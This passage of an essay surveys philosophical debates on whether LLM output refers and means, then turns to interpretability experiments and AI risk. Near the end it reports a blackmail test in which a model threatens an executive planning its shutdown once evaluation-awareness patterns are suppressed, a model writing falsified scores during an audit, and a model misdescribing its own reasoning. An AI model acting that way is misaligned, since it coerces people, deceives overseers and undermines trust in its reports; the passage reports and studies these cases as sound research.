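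LLMs are very sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words keep their usual meaning. His argument covers words such as "not", "every" and "might", which nobody attached to an object by pointing. It also helps him account for some of the ambiguous sentences that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss. If the training data use "Aristotle" for both the philosopher and the shipping magnate, the context may show which one a model's sentence is about. Sometimes nothing will settle which one is meant, but people also produce sentences that are ambiguous in this way.

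Green objects to Koch's claim that developers build LLMs to apply words "in just the same way" as their training texts. A model represents words as lists of numbers based on how often they occur together, which doesn't seem to be how people learn to speak. It also can't look at a beach ball and call it red.

Koch, in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, replies that he was describing what developers built the models to do, which is to continue existing uses of words, rather than how the models work. He also doesn't think reference requires perception, since on Kripke's theory people can refer to things they couldn't recognise. Somebody who couldn't apologise or give a warning could still talk about Obama.

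Koch argues that Green's account also needs intentions. If an English speaker coughs and the noise sounds like "go", she hasn't said the word, because she didn't intend to. Koch concludes that a system without intentions can't perform phatic acts, however good its grammar.

This reply threatens Koch's own theory. He says that design can replace the intention that keeps a name attached to its bearer. If so, it isn't clear why design couldn't also replace the intention to speak English. Developers built the chatbot to produce English sentences, so its output is unlike a cough that happens to sound like a word. Green even describes the machine as one "designed to convey information by means of conventional language".

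Koch has a better objection. He imagines uttering a made-up name, "Buguhajorishka", when by coincidence a person with that name exists. His grammar is perfect, but he clearly hasn't referred to that person. Green could answer that the name isn't part of the speaker's language, but he would then have to explain what makes a name part of a language, and the obvious explanation is a chain of people using it. So grammar may be enough to make a model's output English, but the history of a name's use explains whom it refers to.

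### What the designers intended

Koch and Green both rely on the fact that somebody designed the system. The essay *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* explains the meaning of the output by that fact alone. It denies that an LLM joins a chain of communication, because training doesn't treat the texts as statements by people. It compares training to counting how often "and" appears in books of philosophy, where what Kant meant is irrelevant to the count.

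The meaning comes instead from the people who built the model and intended it to give true and relevant answers. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display can be true because somebody designed it to show the temperature. The designers don't need to have each name in mind. A father and son both called Samuel might share an email account and get automatic messages from their bank addressed to "Samuel". No employee is thinking of either man, but each message refers to one of them because the bank and its customers set up the system together.

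This explanation still requires intentions but, contrary to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, allows them to belong to someone other than the sentence's immediate producer. It also fits how people talk about instruments. People say that a broken thermostat gives a false reading, and a chatbot that gives a wrong answer has similarly failed to do what its makers built it to do.

The comparison with counting is less convincing. Counting how often "and" appears in a book ignores everything else in it. To predict text well, a model has to handle "Tom Jones" differently in a discussion of an eighteenth-century novel than in a review of a Las Vegas concert. The essay itself says that the model has "implicitly internalized a semantics". The essay also bases its account of training partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which ChatGPT said was repeated from published accounts and not based on observing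 itself.

Another problem is how the designers' general intention could make a name refer to a particular person. The essay's answer is that a model treats a name roughly as a bundle of descriptions, but Kripke's objection to descriptions would then apply to models. Most people who have heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano know him for axioms of arithmetic that Richard Dedekind discovered first. If descriptions determined reference, a chatbot's "Peano" might refer to Dedekind. Reference through a chain of uses avoids this result, and externalists can say that training preserves the chain even though the software has no knowledge of it.

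The essay also considers a copy of an LLM that comes into existence by chance, without designers or training data. It says that such a copy would not be stating truths, even if it printed the same text. The copy would still be as useful and as dangerous as the original. If the original could help a criminal write a program that steals passwords, the copy could too, since both would print the same instructions.

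### New names for new things

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accepted that a photocopy keeps the meaning of the original but denied that LLM output does. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) examine the view that LLMs are cultural technologies, like printing presses, which transmit content without creating any. To the objection that LLMs write sentences nobody has written before, they reply that new text can inherit its meaning from the human text behind it. Someone who knows the words "purple" and "giraffe" can understand a sentence about a purple giraffe even if that sentence has never appeared in print.

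New names are harder to explain on accounts where a model's words inherit their reference from human text. Suppose an agent saves a program in a new folder that it names "kestrel", and later reports that it has deleted kestrel. No human text used the word for that folder, so the model can't have inherited the reference. A person in the same situation would have meant the folder by the word. Lederman and Mahowald say that one could explain such cases by crediting LLMs with beliefs, desires and intentions.

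They don't insist on this. They point to interpretationism, a theory on which a system has such attitudes if assuming it has them explains its behaviour well. The theory doesn't require consciousness or great intelligence, so even very simple creatures could have attitudes. Someone who accepts it could reject Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that LLMs lack intentions without rejecting their claim about meaning.

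An externalist has another answer in some cases. Koch allows that an LLM could introduce a name by giving a description, such as "the folder that contains the new program", and that users might then adopt the name. But the name's reference would then depend on the description, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye would ask why this counts as naming if nobody intended to name anything.

### Black holes and rumours

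The philosopher Pete Wolfendale defends the view that model output has meaning, without crediting current models with minds. He opposes what he calls post-Searlean criticism, which includes arguments such as Bender's that follow Searle in treating the machine as a shuffler of symbols. In a passage that Belshaw quotes in *LLMs are "in the game, even if they’re not strictly playing it."*, Wolfendale complains that "meaning" often stands in for other ideas, so that somebody who says a model doesn't know what it is talking about can dismiss its ability to communicate or reason without examining how it does either.

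According to Belshaw, Wolfendale begins a reply to the grounding argument by pointing out that most people have seen little of what they talk about. They can still talk meaningfully about black holes, stock markets or bowel cancer because they belong to a community with experts in those subjects. If people's words can get meaning from experts in this way, the output of a model trained on the same community's writing might get some too.

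This weakens the demand for first-hand contact with each thing a speaker mentions, but it doesn't show that a speaker could do without first-hand contact altogether. A person who knows about black holes only second-hand has still seen dark places, dropped things and watched water run down a drain, and may understand the experts partly by comparison with these. Harnad's learner could work out what a zebra was only after learning to recognise horses and stripes. Wolfendale's position depends on the externalist claim that content comes from the community's contact with the world and not only from the speaker's.

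On intention, Wolfendale compares LLM output with a rumour. Suppose people in a town are saying that a local bank is about to fail. Nobody can find out who started the story, it has changed as it spread, and perhaps no one ever meant exactly what people are now saying. The rumour still has content. It is true or false, and people who believe it may rush to withdraw their money.

The comparison is a good argument against the idea that a statement needs one author who meant it. But each person who repeats a rumour usually intends to say something about the bank. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept that a rumour has meaning because many people meant something like it, and still deny that text has meaning when a model assembled it without meaning anything. Wolfendale has to answer that the people who wrote the training data are connected closely enough to the output to play the same part as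 the people who repeat a rumour.

Wolfendale still denies that current models have beliefs, intentions or a stable view of the world. He thinks the main difference between people and models is that a person who makes a claim can be asked for her reasons and may have to change her mind. A chatbot will produce reasons on request and often changes its answer when a user objects, but it may give the original answer again in the next conversation. He therefore describes LLMs as in the game without strictly playing it. People sometimes come close to this when they gossip or repeat things they haven't thought about.

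### Norms, inferences and answerability

Wolfendale's game is one of giving and asking for reasons, an idea that Robert Brandom developed into a theory of meaning. For Brandom, the meaning of a sentence depends on what follows from it and what would justify it. A person who says that the capital of France is Paris is committed to Paris being in France, and can't also say that the capital is Lyon. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (Arai and Tsugawa, 2024) proposes this theory as a framework for understanding LLMs, because it doesn't start from links between individual words and things.

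Reto Gubelmann, another philosopher, also rejects Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as a link between forms and something else. He argues that the symbol grounding problem doesn't apply to LLMs. It arises for theories that treat thinking as operations on internal symbols, because those theories have to explain what connects the symbols to the world. Words in a public language don't need such a connection if the norms for using them give them their meaning. Similarly, a chess piece is a bishop because of how the rules allow it to move, and it doesn't have to refer to anything.

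Norms can give a sentence meaning without making its producer responsible for it. Gubelmann himself has argued that LLMs can't yet perform speech acts, such as asserting or promising. If an airline's chatbot tells a customer she will get a refund, the sentence has the form of a promise. But the chatbot has no money or reputation to lose, so any commitment has to be the airline's.

Poibeau's *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* uses Brandom's ideas to shift attention from reference to this kind of commitment. A model may refer successfully to a person and still say something false about them, or contradict itself a day later. So even if Koch is completely right about names, he hasn't shown that anyone should believe what a chatbot says. The title of anotherpanacea's essay, *Denotation Without Answerability*, names the situation in which a model's words pick something out but the model doesn't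 answer for what they say.

Another way to explain meaning without a speaker's intentions is to start from the language as a whole. Gareth Evans distinguished people who know the bearer of a name, and so keep the name attached to the right person, from people who pick it up from them and rely on that practice. An LLM could belong to the second group. Ruth Millikan compared words with biological traits, which survive because of what they do. People keep copying "Paris" because it helps them coordinate their talk and travel around one city, and that is its function wherever it appears.

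On either theory, a word can be about something even if whatever produced it has no thoughts, because its meaning depends on a language that already exists. Similarly, a banknote from a cash machine has value because of a system of exchange. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could repeat their point about "boot", that somebody still has to intend one set of conventions rather than another.

### Five kinds of grounding

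These theories concern the words a model produces, while Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask whether anything inside the model could be about the world. They call this the vector grounding problem, after Harnad's symbol grounding problem, because neural networks work with vectors, or lists of numbers, where older AI programs used symbols. Hattiangadi and Schoubye cite the problem as a reason to deny that LLMs could have the attitudes that meaning requires.

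Mollo and Millière think people have confused at least five things when they talk about grounding:

- **Referential grounding** connects an internal state to the thing it is about, for instance to Paris.
- **Sensorimotor grounding** connects a word to perception and action, such as remembering the smell of the Métro.
- **Relational grounding** connects it to other words or states, such as those for France and for capital cities.
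- **Communicative grounding** is the work that people in a conversation do to make sure they understand each other, for instance by checking which Paris somebody means.
- **Epistemic grounding** connects a claim to a source of facts, such as an atlas or a database.

When a company connects its chatbot to a search engine and calls the answers "grounded", it means the last of these. The connection may make the answers more accurate, but it doesn't settle what the words refer to. Mollo and Millière argue that referential grounding is the kind that matters for the philosophical problem.

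On some theories of mental representation, a state must meet two conditions to represent a thing. It must carry information about the thing, which requires some causal connection, however indirect. It must also have the function of carrying that information, because of a history of learning or selection. The second condition makes error possible. A fuel gauge stuck on "full" is wrong, not just uninformative, because its function is to show how much fuel is left.

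The first condition is fairly easy to meet. What people write about Paris depends partly on Paris, so patterns in text carry information about the city. The second is harder, because pre-training rewards a model for predicting text, whether or not it is true. If a false story about Paris is common enough, the model is rewarded for repeating it. Mollo and Millière give most weight to later training with human feedback. When raters reward true answers and penalise false ones, training selects internal states partly for how well they match the world.

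This disputes Bender and Koller's premise that a model learns only from form, since a rater's judgement adds something that the text doesn't contain. Bender and Koller had already said that their argument didn't cover models that learn from more than form, so the disagreement is smaller than it seems. Mollo and Millière go further and argue that cameras or bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A picture supplies a model with only more numbers unless training gives the resulting internal states the function of tracking what the picture shows.

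Training on human feedback may select a model's states for pleasing raters, with truth as a side effect, because raters often can't check an answer and may prefer one that sounds confident. Automatic checks are stricter, because a program that crashes fails however convincing it looks. If this theory is right, a model could have well-grounded states about code and poorly grounded ones about medieval history, so it would be a mistake to give one verdict for the whole system.

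A related proposal starts from a model's internal states instead of the world. As anotherpanacea explains, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied to Bender and Koller that a model may acquire something important about meaning through conceptual roles, the patterns of inference that connect these states. A state that leads from "Paris" to "France" and "the Seine" in the right ways would be at least part of a concept of Paris. The example of English* was meant to show what this account leaves out, since speakers of English* could have all the same patterns of inference and be talking about something else.

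### Crediting the whole system with a mind

Almost everyone discussed so far accepts that LLMs have no beliefs or intentions. In *Going Whole Hog*, however, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent that understands, knows, wants and intends things. They make no claim about whether it is conscious.

Cappelen and Dever begin with ordinary observations of what ChatGPT does, such as answering questions and making suggestions. They then add assumptions about how mental abilities are connected. Answering a question correctly generally requires knowing the answer, knowing something involves believing it, and making a suggestion is an action, which involves intentions. Someone who accepts the observations and these connections ends up accepting that ChatGPT has most of a mind. Cappelen and Dever treat the behaviour as evidence of mental states, but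 they don't claim that having a mind is only a matter of behaving or functioning in certain ways.

They identify two mistakes in their opponents' reasoning. The first is to conclude that an LLM can't think because it is "just" something else, such as a next-word predictor. A brain could also be described as just cells exchanging signals. The second is to infer from poor performance that a model lacks an ability. Somebody who loses every game of chess still plays chess, and a model that makes mistakes in reasoning may be reasoning badly.

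Cappelen and Dever spend much of the book answering what they call the "Game of Lacks", in which a critic names something that LLMs lack, such as a body, grounding or the right kind of intentions, and claims that thinking requires it. They ask each time whether LLMs really lack it and whether thinking requires it. They often compare LLMs with people who differ from most others. For example, a person blind from birth can talk meaningfully about colours, so seeing colours can't be necessary for talking meaningfully about them.

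This is a useful check on critics, who do tend to move from one missing ingredient to another. But showing that no single ingredient is necessary doesn't show that a system could do without all of them. A blind person, for example, lacks sight but can still touch and hear, remember yesterday and be embarrassed by a mistake.

The first step is also open to dispute, because a calculator answers questions about sums and few people would say that it believes the results. Cappelen and Dever could reply that ChatGPT does far more than a calculator. A critic who doubts that ChatGPT literally answers questions will still think that the description of the evidence assumes the conclusion. Cappelen and Dever, however, argue in part of their book that such descriptions are more than metaphor.

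Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, take a more cautious position. The four philosophers, two of whom worked at Google, assess two common arguments that LLMs have no mental lives. The first is that their impressive behaviour breaks down when conditions change slightly. For example, an irrelevant clause about small kiwis led models to the wrong total. The second is that we can explain the behaviour by how training produced it, without mentioning a mind. The philosophers find both arguments powerful against the claim that LLMs have minds like ours, but not decisive against every claim that LLMs have mental states. They suggest that it may be reasonable to credit an LLM with beliefs or knowledge in an undemanding sense, but much riskier to credit it with conscious experience.

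If LLMs had beliefs in this undemanding sense, the claim that they have no attitudes at all would be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that such a belief isn't the kind of intention that gives words their meaning.

### One sentence on each account

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about France, and the model produces the sentence "The capital of France is Paris."

| Account | Does the sentence mean that Paris is the capital of France? | Claim in dispute |
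|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller | It has that conventional meaning, but a model trained only on text doesn't know it | None |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | No; the reader treats it as if somebody had meant it | None |
| Koch | "Paris" and "France" refer to the city and the country, through chains of use | The producer needs intentions |
| Green | Yes; it is a grammatical English sentence from a system sensitive to grammar | The producer needs intentions |
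| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | Yes; the designers built the model to produce true answers | The intentions must be the producer's own |
| Wolfendale | Yes, in the way that a rumour has content | Meaning needs first-hand contact and an author who meant it |
| Gubelmann | Yes, if it fits the norms for using those words | Meaning is a link between words and something else |
| Piantadosi and Hill | At least partly, if the model's states for Paris and France are related in the right ways | Text holds too little information |
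| Mollo and Millière | The model's internal state can be about Paris if training gave it that job | The model learns only from form |
| Cappelen and Dever | Yes, and the model believes it | LLMs have no intentions |

A reader who takes the sentence at face value learns the same fact on every account. The accounts differ more visibly when the output is wrong. If the model had written that the capital of Australia is Sydney, Green would call the sentence false, though nobody had lied. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that only the reader's belief was false. Cappelen and Dever could ask whether the model was mistaken or was trying to deceive. On all of these accounts, a tourist who relied on the sentence to visit the Australian parliament would fly to the wrong city.

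## Whether a lack of understanding limits what a system can do

Even if a chatbot doesn't understand its own sentences, each conclusion about what it can do or how dangerous it is needs its own argument. Critics who say it lacks understanding often draw such conclusions. Some predict that it will never reason properly or discover anything new. Others infer that it can't be very dangerous. The TechCentral.ie column, for example, argued that an LLM can't decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind.

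### Prediction or description

The claim that a system "doesn't understand" can be a prediction that it will fail at certain tasks, in which case success at those tasks is evidence against the claim. It can also be a description of what kind of thing the system is, and that description would still be true even if the system did every task perfectly.

Durt, Froese and Fuchs, in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, read much of the classic criticism of AI as predicting that a lack of understanding would limit what a system could do. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, argued that a computer could store millions of facts and still lack common sense, because it wouldn't know which facts were relevant in a given situation. Durt and colleagues reply that GPT-3 often did seem to know, at least in a practical sense. They add that authors who concede that computation may be enough for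 human-like behaviour often fall back on saying that this isn't "real" understanding.

| Author | Claim | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Dreyfus | Computers can't sense what is relevant, so there are things they can't do | Predictive |
| Searle | Following rules isn't understanding, even if every answer is good | Descriptive |
| Bender and Koller | The octopus doesn't know what "coconut" refers to, and will fail when the bear attacks | Both |
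| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | LLM output has no literal meaning, though it is unquestionably useful | Descriptive |
| Durt and colleagues | LLMs reproduce patterns of language use without understanding, and will probably keep improving | Descriptive |

Bender's later statements are harder to classify. She denies that "stochastic parrot" is a hypothesis, which puts her on the descriptive side. But The Student Life gives the title of her lecture as "Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot", which is good advice only if the answers are likely to be bad or unreliable. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* paraphrases her as saying that these systems don't reason or create. Researchers can look for reasoning if the word means working through intermediate steps to a conclusion, but no experiment on a model's performance will settle the question if it means something only a conscious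 person can do.

A critic can't use the descriptive reading to forecast failure. A chess program doesn't want to win, but anyone who bet against it for that reason would lose money. To get a forecast, the critic has to add a premise:

1. LLMs don't understand.
2. Only a system that understands can do a certain task.
3. Therefore LLMs can't do that task.

If an LLM then does the task, at least one premise is false. Durt and colleagues point out that if understanding and meaningful language were as closely linked as the classic arguments suppose, LLMs' success would be a reason to credit them with understanding. So each time a model succeeds, the first premise becomes harder to defend for a critic who insists on the second.

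Durt and colleagues reject the second premise. They think part of a word's meaning lies in patterns in how people use it, so software that captures those patterns can rearrange them into text that makes new sense to a reader. People do something similar when they speak. They often begin a sentence without knowing how it will end, and familiar phrases help them finish it. On this view, a model's fluency is better evidence about the regularity of human language than about the model's mind.

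### The same answers from different machinery

Performance alone doesn't show how a system produces its answers. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner describe a machine, now usually called Blockhead, that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. A large team has stored in it a good reply to everything a questioner might say. Blockhead converses as well as an adult, but it only looks up replies, and most philosophers agree that it isn't intelligent.

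Nobody could build Blockhead, because even a table covering every string of 20 words from a vocabulary of only 1,000 would need 10⁶⁰ entries. But a model trained on trillions of tokens might do some of what Blockhead does by retrieving near copies of its training text. Millière and Buckner suggest treating this as the null hypothesis, the default explanation that evidence has to rule out, and they conclude that LLMs do more than retrieve.

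The difference matters for the predictive reading because a system that only looks things up will fail when a question is new enough, while one that works out intermediate steps may not. Researchers have tried to tell the two kinds of system apart by examining and changing the numbers inside models.

### A model that learned a board game from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did this with a small model trained on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model, Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, such as "A4", without the rules or any indication that there was a board.

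After the model was trained on 20 million random games, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then trained another version without the games that began with one particular move of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still 0.02%, so it can't have been repeating memorised games.

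Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT kept track of the board by training probes, which are small separate programs that predict the state of each square from the model's internal numbers. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. The same kind of probe got roughly 26% wrong on an untrained model, so most of the information came from Othello-GPT's training rather than from the probe.

The model might have contained this information without using it, so Li and colleagues altered its internal numbers until the probe's output showed that a single square had changed, then let the model continue. Its predictions now closely matched the altered board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. The method worked even for arrangements of discs that no legal game could produce.

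Later work strengthened the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports a simpler kind of representation in the same model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) found evidence that seven language models represent the board.

These experiments refute the claim that a system trained to predict sequences can learn only a long list of surface correlations, but not Bender and Koller's claim about meaning. Othello-GPT connects "A4" to other moves and to an internal record of the board, but it has never encountered a disc. Othello is also an easy case, because a complete list of moves determines where every disc is, while a newspaper article leaves out nearly everything about the town it describes. Li and colleagues left open whether their results would extend to ordinary language.

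### Tracing steps inside Claude

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic studied a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a substitute for parts of the network from components that were easier to interpret, and mapped how these influenced each other. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the map showed a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. They then replaced the internal pattern for Texas with the one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

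The map describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers also had to intervene in the original. They report that the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Where it worked, it showed that the model had combined two facts instead of retrieving a stored answer.

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, used a different tool, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the internal pattern that, on average across 1,000 sample prompts, makes the model more likely to produce that word now or later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment, including words the model never writes. About 25 of these patterns are typically active at once in the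 network's middle layers.

Gurnee and colleagues asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The model's internal pattern for "spider" became active, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

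Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the patterns for the answers themselves, to check whether the pattern for "ant" simply has some of "6" mixed into it. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers, as one would expect if the model first identifies the animal and then recalls how many legs it has.

They also tested whether the model uses one pattern for many purposes. When they replaced the pattern for France with the one for China, answers about the capital, language and continent all changed to fit. But only 76 of 192 swaps involving countries, months, animals and numbers produced the expected answer, rising to 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Swaps involving numbers worked badly, either because the model handles numbers some other way or because the lens doesn't capture how it handles them.

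In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped Spanish for French. The model then said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote in fluent Spanish. The same information guided all of these tasks, but by different routes. It would be hard to say whether the model "knew" the passage was in Spanish, and a yes or no wouldn't predict which answers the swap would change.

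Finally, they suppressed the most active patterns at every point in the text. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its accuracy fell almost to zero on questions that needed two reasoning steps it didn't write out. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less if it could write out its working. A model may therefore use separate machinery for familiar and unfamiliar questions, and failure on one kind is weak evidence of failure on the other.

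Anthropic was studying its own products, so outside checks matter. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired the study, also commented on it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that Anthropic's report was still changing as they wrote, partly in response to their queries.

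The study is strong evidence that these models use intermediate steps to choose at least some words, but much weaker evidence about meaning. The lens identifies a pattern by its effect on words the model might produce, so the pattern for "spider" is tied to the word "spider" and leads to the word "eight". Those ties could exist in a model that had no connection with spiders. Someone who thinks meaning consists partly in how ideas lead to each other will be impressed, but Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that speakers of English* would produce a model with the same patterns.

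### New mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of the predictive reading because a correct proof of a new theorem can't be a copy of an old answer. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians have had almost no time to examine them.

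The Lean software confirms that a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a person must still check that the formal statement expresses the intended problem. A paper with an impressive title can prove a theorem that was easy or that nobody needed, so the number of manuscripts doesn't show how important the work is.

OpenAI's model has almost certainly had training beyond text prediction, so Bender and Koller's argument does not apply to it. But the checked proofs make it very hard to argue that current systems must fail at original mathematics because they lack understanding.

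Mathematics also suits a system that works only with form unusually well, because a program can check a Lean proof without reference to what the symbols stand for. No comparable program can check whether a letter of condolence will comfort its recipient, so a model's success at proofs is weak evidence of how well it handles such tasks.

### Reliability and correction

Someone can accept these successes and still doubt that a system without understanding can work unsupervised. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, grant that such systems can match or exceed people on average. They worry that the systems fail in different ways from people, making mistakes that look nonsensical to us. They think this matters most where nobody can reverse a decision, as in military operations.

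A system can be riskier than a person without making more mistakes, if it makes different kinds of mistakes. Suppose a clerk and a model each decide 1,000 cases and get 20 wrong. Sixteen of the clerk's mistakes are in the 100 hardest cases, while the model's are spread evenly. A supervisor who rechecks the 100 hardest cases will catch 16 of the clerk's mistakes but only about two of the model's. Supervisors usually check the cases a person would be likely to get wrong, so they may miss more of a machine's mistakes.

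Correcting a mistake also requires finding out how it happened. A clerk can explain her reasoning, and her manager can show her where it went wrong. A model will also give an explanation, but it may not describe what the model did. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one. But their tracing had shown that one set of components estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit.

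This is a serious argument for limiting what people delegate to AI, but a lack of understanding may not be the cause of the problem. People who understand arithmetic can also give false accounts of how they reached an answer. Developers may be able to check a model's explanation in ways that nobody can check a person's. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, the Jacobian lens showed the pattern for "manipulation" as the model wrote falsified scores to a file.

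Researchers can also correct some behaviour without first settling whether a model understands. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model only on what it would say if somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect on its principles. It then behaved dishonestly less often in tests where nobody interrupted it. But that doesn't give researchers the confidence a manager has that a good employee won't repeat a mistake once she sees why it was wrong.

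A model, like the airline's chatbot, can't be held accountable for its mistakes, however accurate it is. A bridge can't be either, but people still drive over it because engineers and public authorities are responsible for its safety. A model's lack of accountability is therefore a reason to decide who will be responsible for its work and to keep some decisions for people, but it doesn't imply that the model will do the work badly.

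### From parrots to flocks

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, has tried to separate this kind of criticism from predictions of failure. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026), he accepted that agents can write code and rewrite it until it works, but maintained that the parrot description "holds". He called a system of many interacting models a "stochastic flock".

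He later wrote in his newsletter, Cybernetic Forests, that he was stepping back from the parrot frame for agentic systems. His reasons were mostly about communication. After defending the phrase to a room of people who design agents, he realised that many people stop listening when they hear it. Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the original paper, had published a piece headed "AI is not a stochastic parrot", which made him wonder whether "flocks" was the right extension. He also doubted he was the best person to defend Bender's work, since she had criticized his own approach.

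None of these reasons is evidence that the description is false, and Salvaggio says he doesn't disagree with it. His one reservation is about the phrase "without any reference to meaning", because some media scholars use "meaning" in a way that would include what LLMs draw on. He reads the original paper as describing what people can reliably infer from a model's output, not what the model can do.

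Salvaggio also argues that expert criticism never depended on LLMs being useless. That is true of complaints about energy use, biased data and the treatment of data labelers, but not of the whole debate, because Bender and Koller forecast specific failures. Still, critics now have good reason not to base their case on LLMs being useless because, as Bowman warned, people who find a system useful have little reason to trust critics who say it isn't.

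His own examples are of software that works well enough for people to adopt. He imagines a rural town that generates a program to schedule rubbish collection, then finds that residents' requests have been going into a spreadsheet that the program deletes every night. He also writes that "systems that don't work would pose no threat to labor". Blix and Glimmer's argument about employers' threats gives a reason to doubt this.

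### From meaning to danger

To judge whether an agent might break into a computer, a security team needs to know which commands the agent can issue and how it tends to use them. A theory of meaning adds very little. Anthropic's researchers showed this unintentionally when they applied the Jacobian lens to a blackmail test, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 never threatened blackmail in this test, but the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the emails.

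When the researchers switched off patterns like these, the model did sometimes threaten blackmail. Such a threat would be a problem for the executive who received it, and for a company that had relied on the model's good behaviour in tests, whether or not the pattern for "fake" meant anything to the model.

The TechCentral.ie argument fails because an agent can carry out a harmful series of actions without deciding anything in the way a person would. To show that an agent won't do this, a critic would have to argue that it lacks the necessary skills or access, or that people would stop it in time. LeCun's claims about limits on planning are at least the right kind of argument, because tests can support or refute them.

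Some questions about risk do depend on what a system is. If AI systems could suffer, developers might harm the systems themselves. Anthropic says its experiments don't show whether Claude has experiences. In one of them, suppressing the patterns the lens finds made the model's descriptions of its own experience flat and mechanical, but had the same effect on descriptions of an imagined person waiting for bad news. The result is evidence about how the model writes about feelings, not about whether it has any. This exception also concerns experience more than meaning, since a creature with no language can suffer.

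A more common exception is that people trust something that seems to be speaking to them. In an interview with The Markup, Timnit Gebru described a Palestinian man who posted "good morning" on Facebook. The site's software translated it as "attack them", and the man was arrested. The translation was so fluent that nothing in it suggested a mistake, so nobody was prompted to ask a person who could read the original, as they might have been if the sentence had been clumsy.

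Agents may make this problem worse. Making Science Public's *Stochastic flock* (2026) suggests that users may mistake the complexity and fluency of a group of agents for real listening or understanding. Telling users that nobody meant the words could make them more careful, so Bender has a practical reason to keep making the point. But the protection comes from the habit of checking, which users need even if Cappelen and Dever are right that ChatGPT has beliefs. A police officer who thought the translation software understood Arabic perfectly would still have needed to ask someone who could read the post, as would one who thought it understood nothing.

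## Which harms depend on what the systems can do

The arrest over the mistranslated post took more than a bad translation. The police had to believe the software, the software had to be running on a site that the police were reading, and nobody who knew Arabic looked at the original first. Almost any harm from AI depends in this way on four factors:

- actual capability, or what the system can do under the conditions in question
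- believed capability, or what people who rely on the system, or guard against it, think it can do
- access, meaning who can use the system and what it can reach, such as the internet or a bank account
- safeguards, meaning whatever blocks or catches harmful output, from an automatic filter to a colleague who checks the work

We can test how much a harm depends on capability by imagining a weaker system while keeping the other three factors fixed. An agent that breaks into computers would do much less damage if it were less skilled, so this harm grows with capability. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice would do more damage if it were less accurate and people trusted it just as much, so this harm grows with the gap between what people believe the chatbot can do and what it can actually do. A program that rejects insurance claims for an insurer that wants to reject them would do about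 as much damage if it were far less accurate, so this harm requires little capability.

Anthropic's products show that danger can change while capability stays the same. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests about biology and computer security. Mythos relaxes some of those blocks, but only for people and organisations Anthropic has vetted. The company can also adjust the blocks at any time. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier model, Fable 5, by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too much harmless work. It kept the blocks on virology and toxicology work that could be used for good or harm.

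### The break-in at Hugging Face

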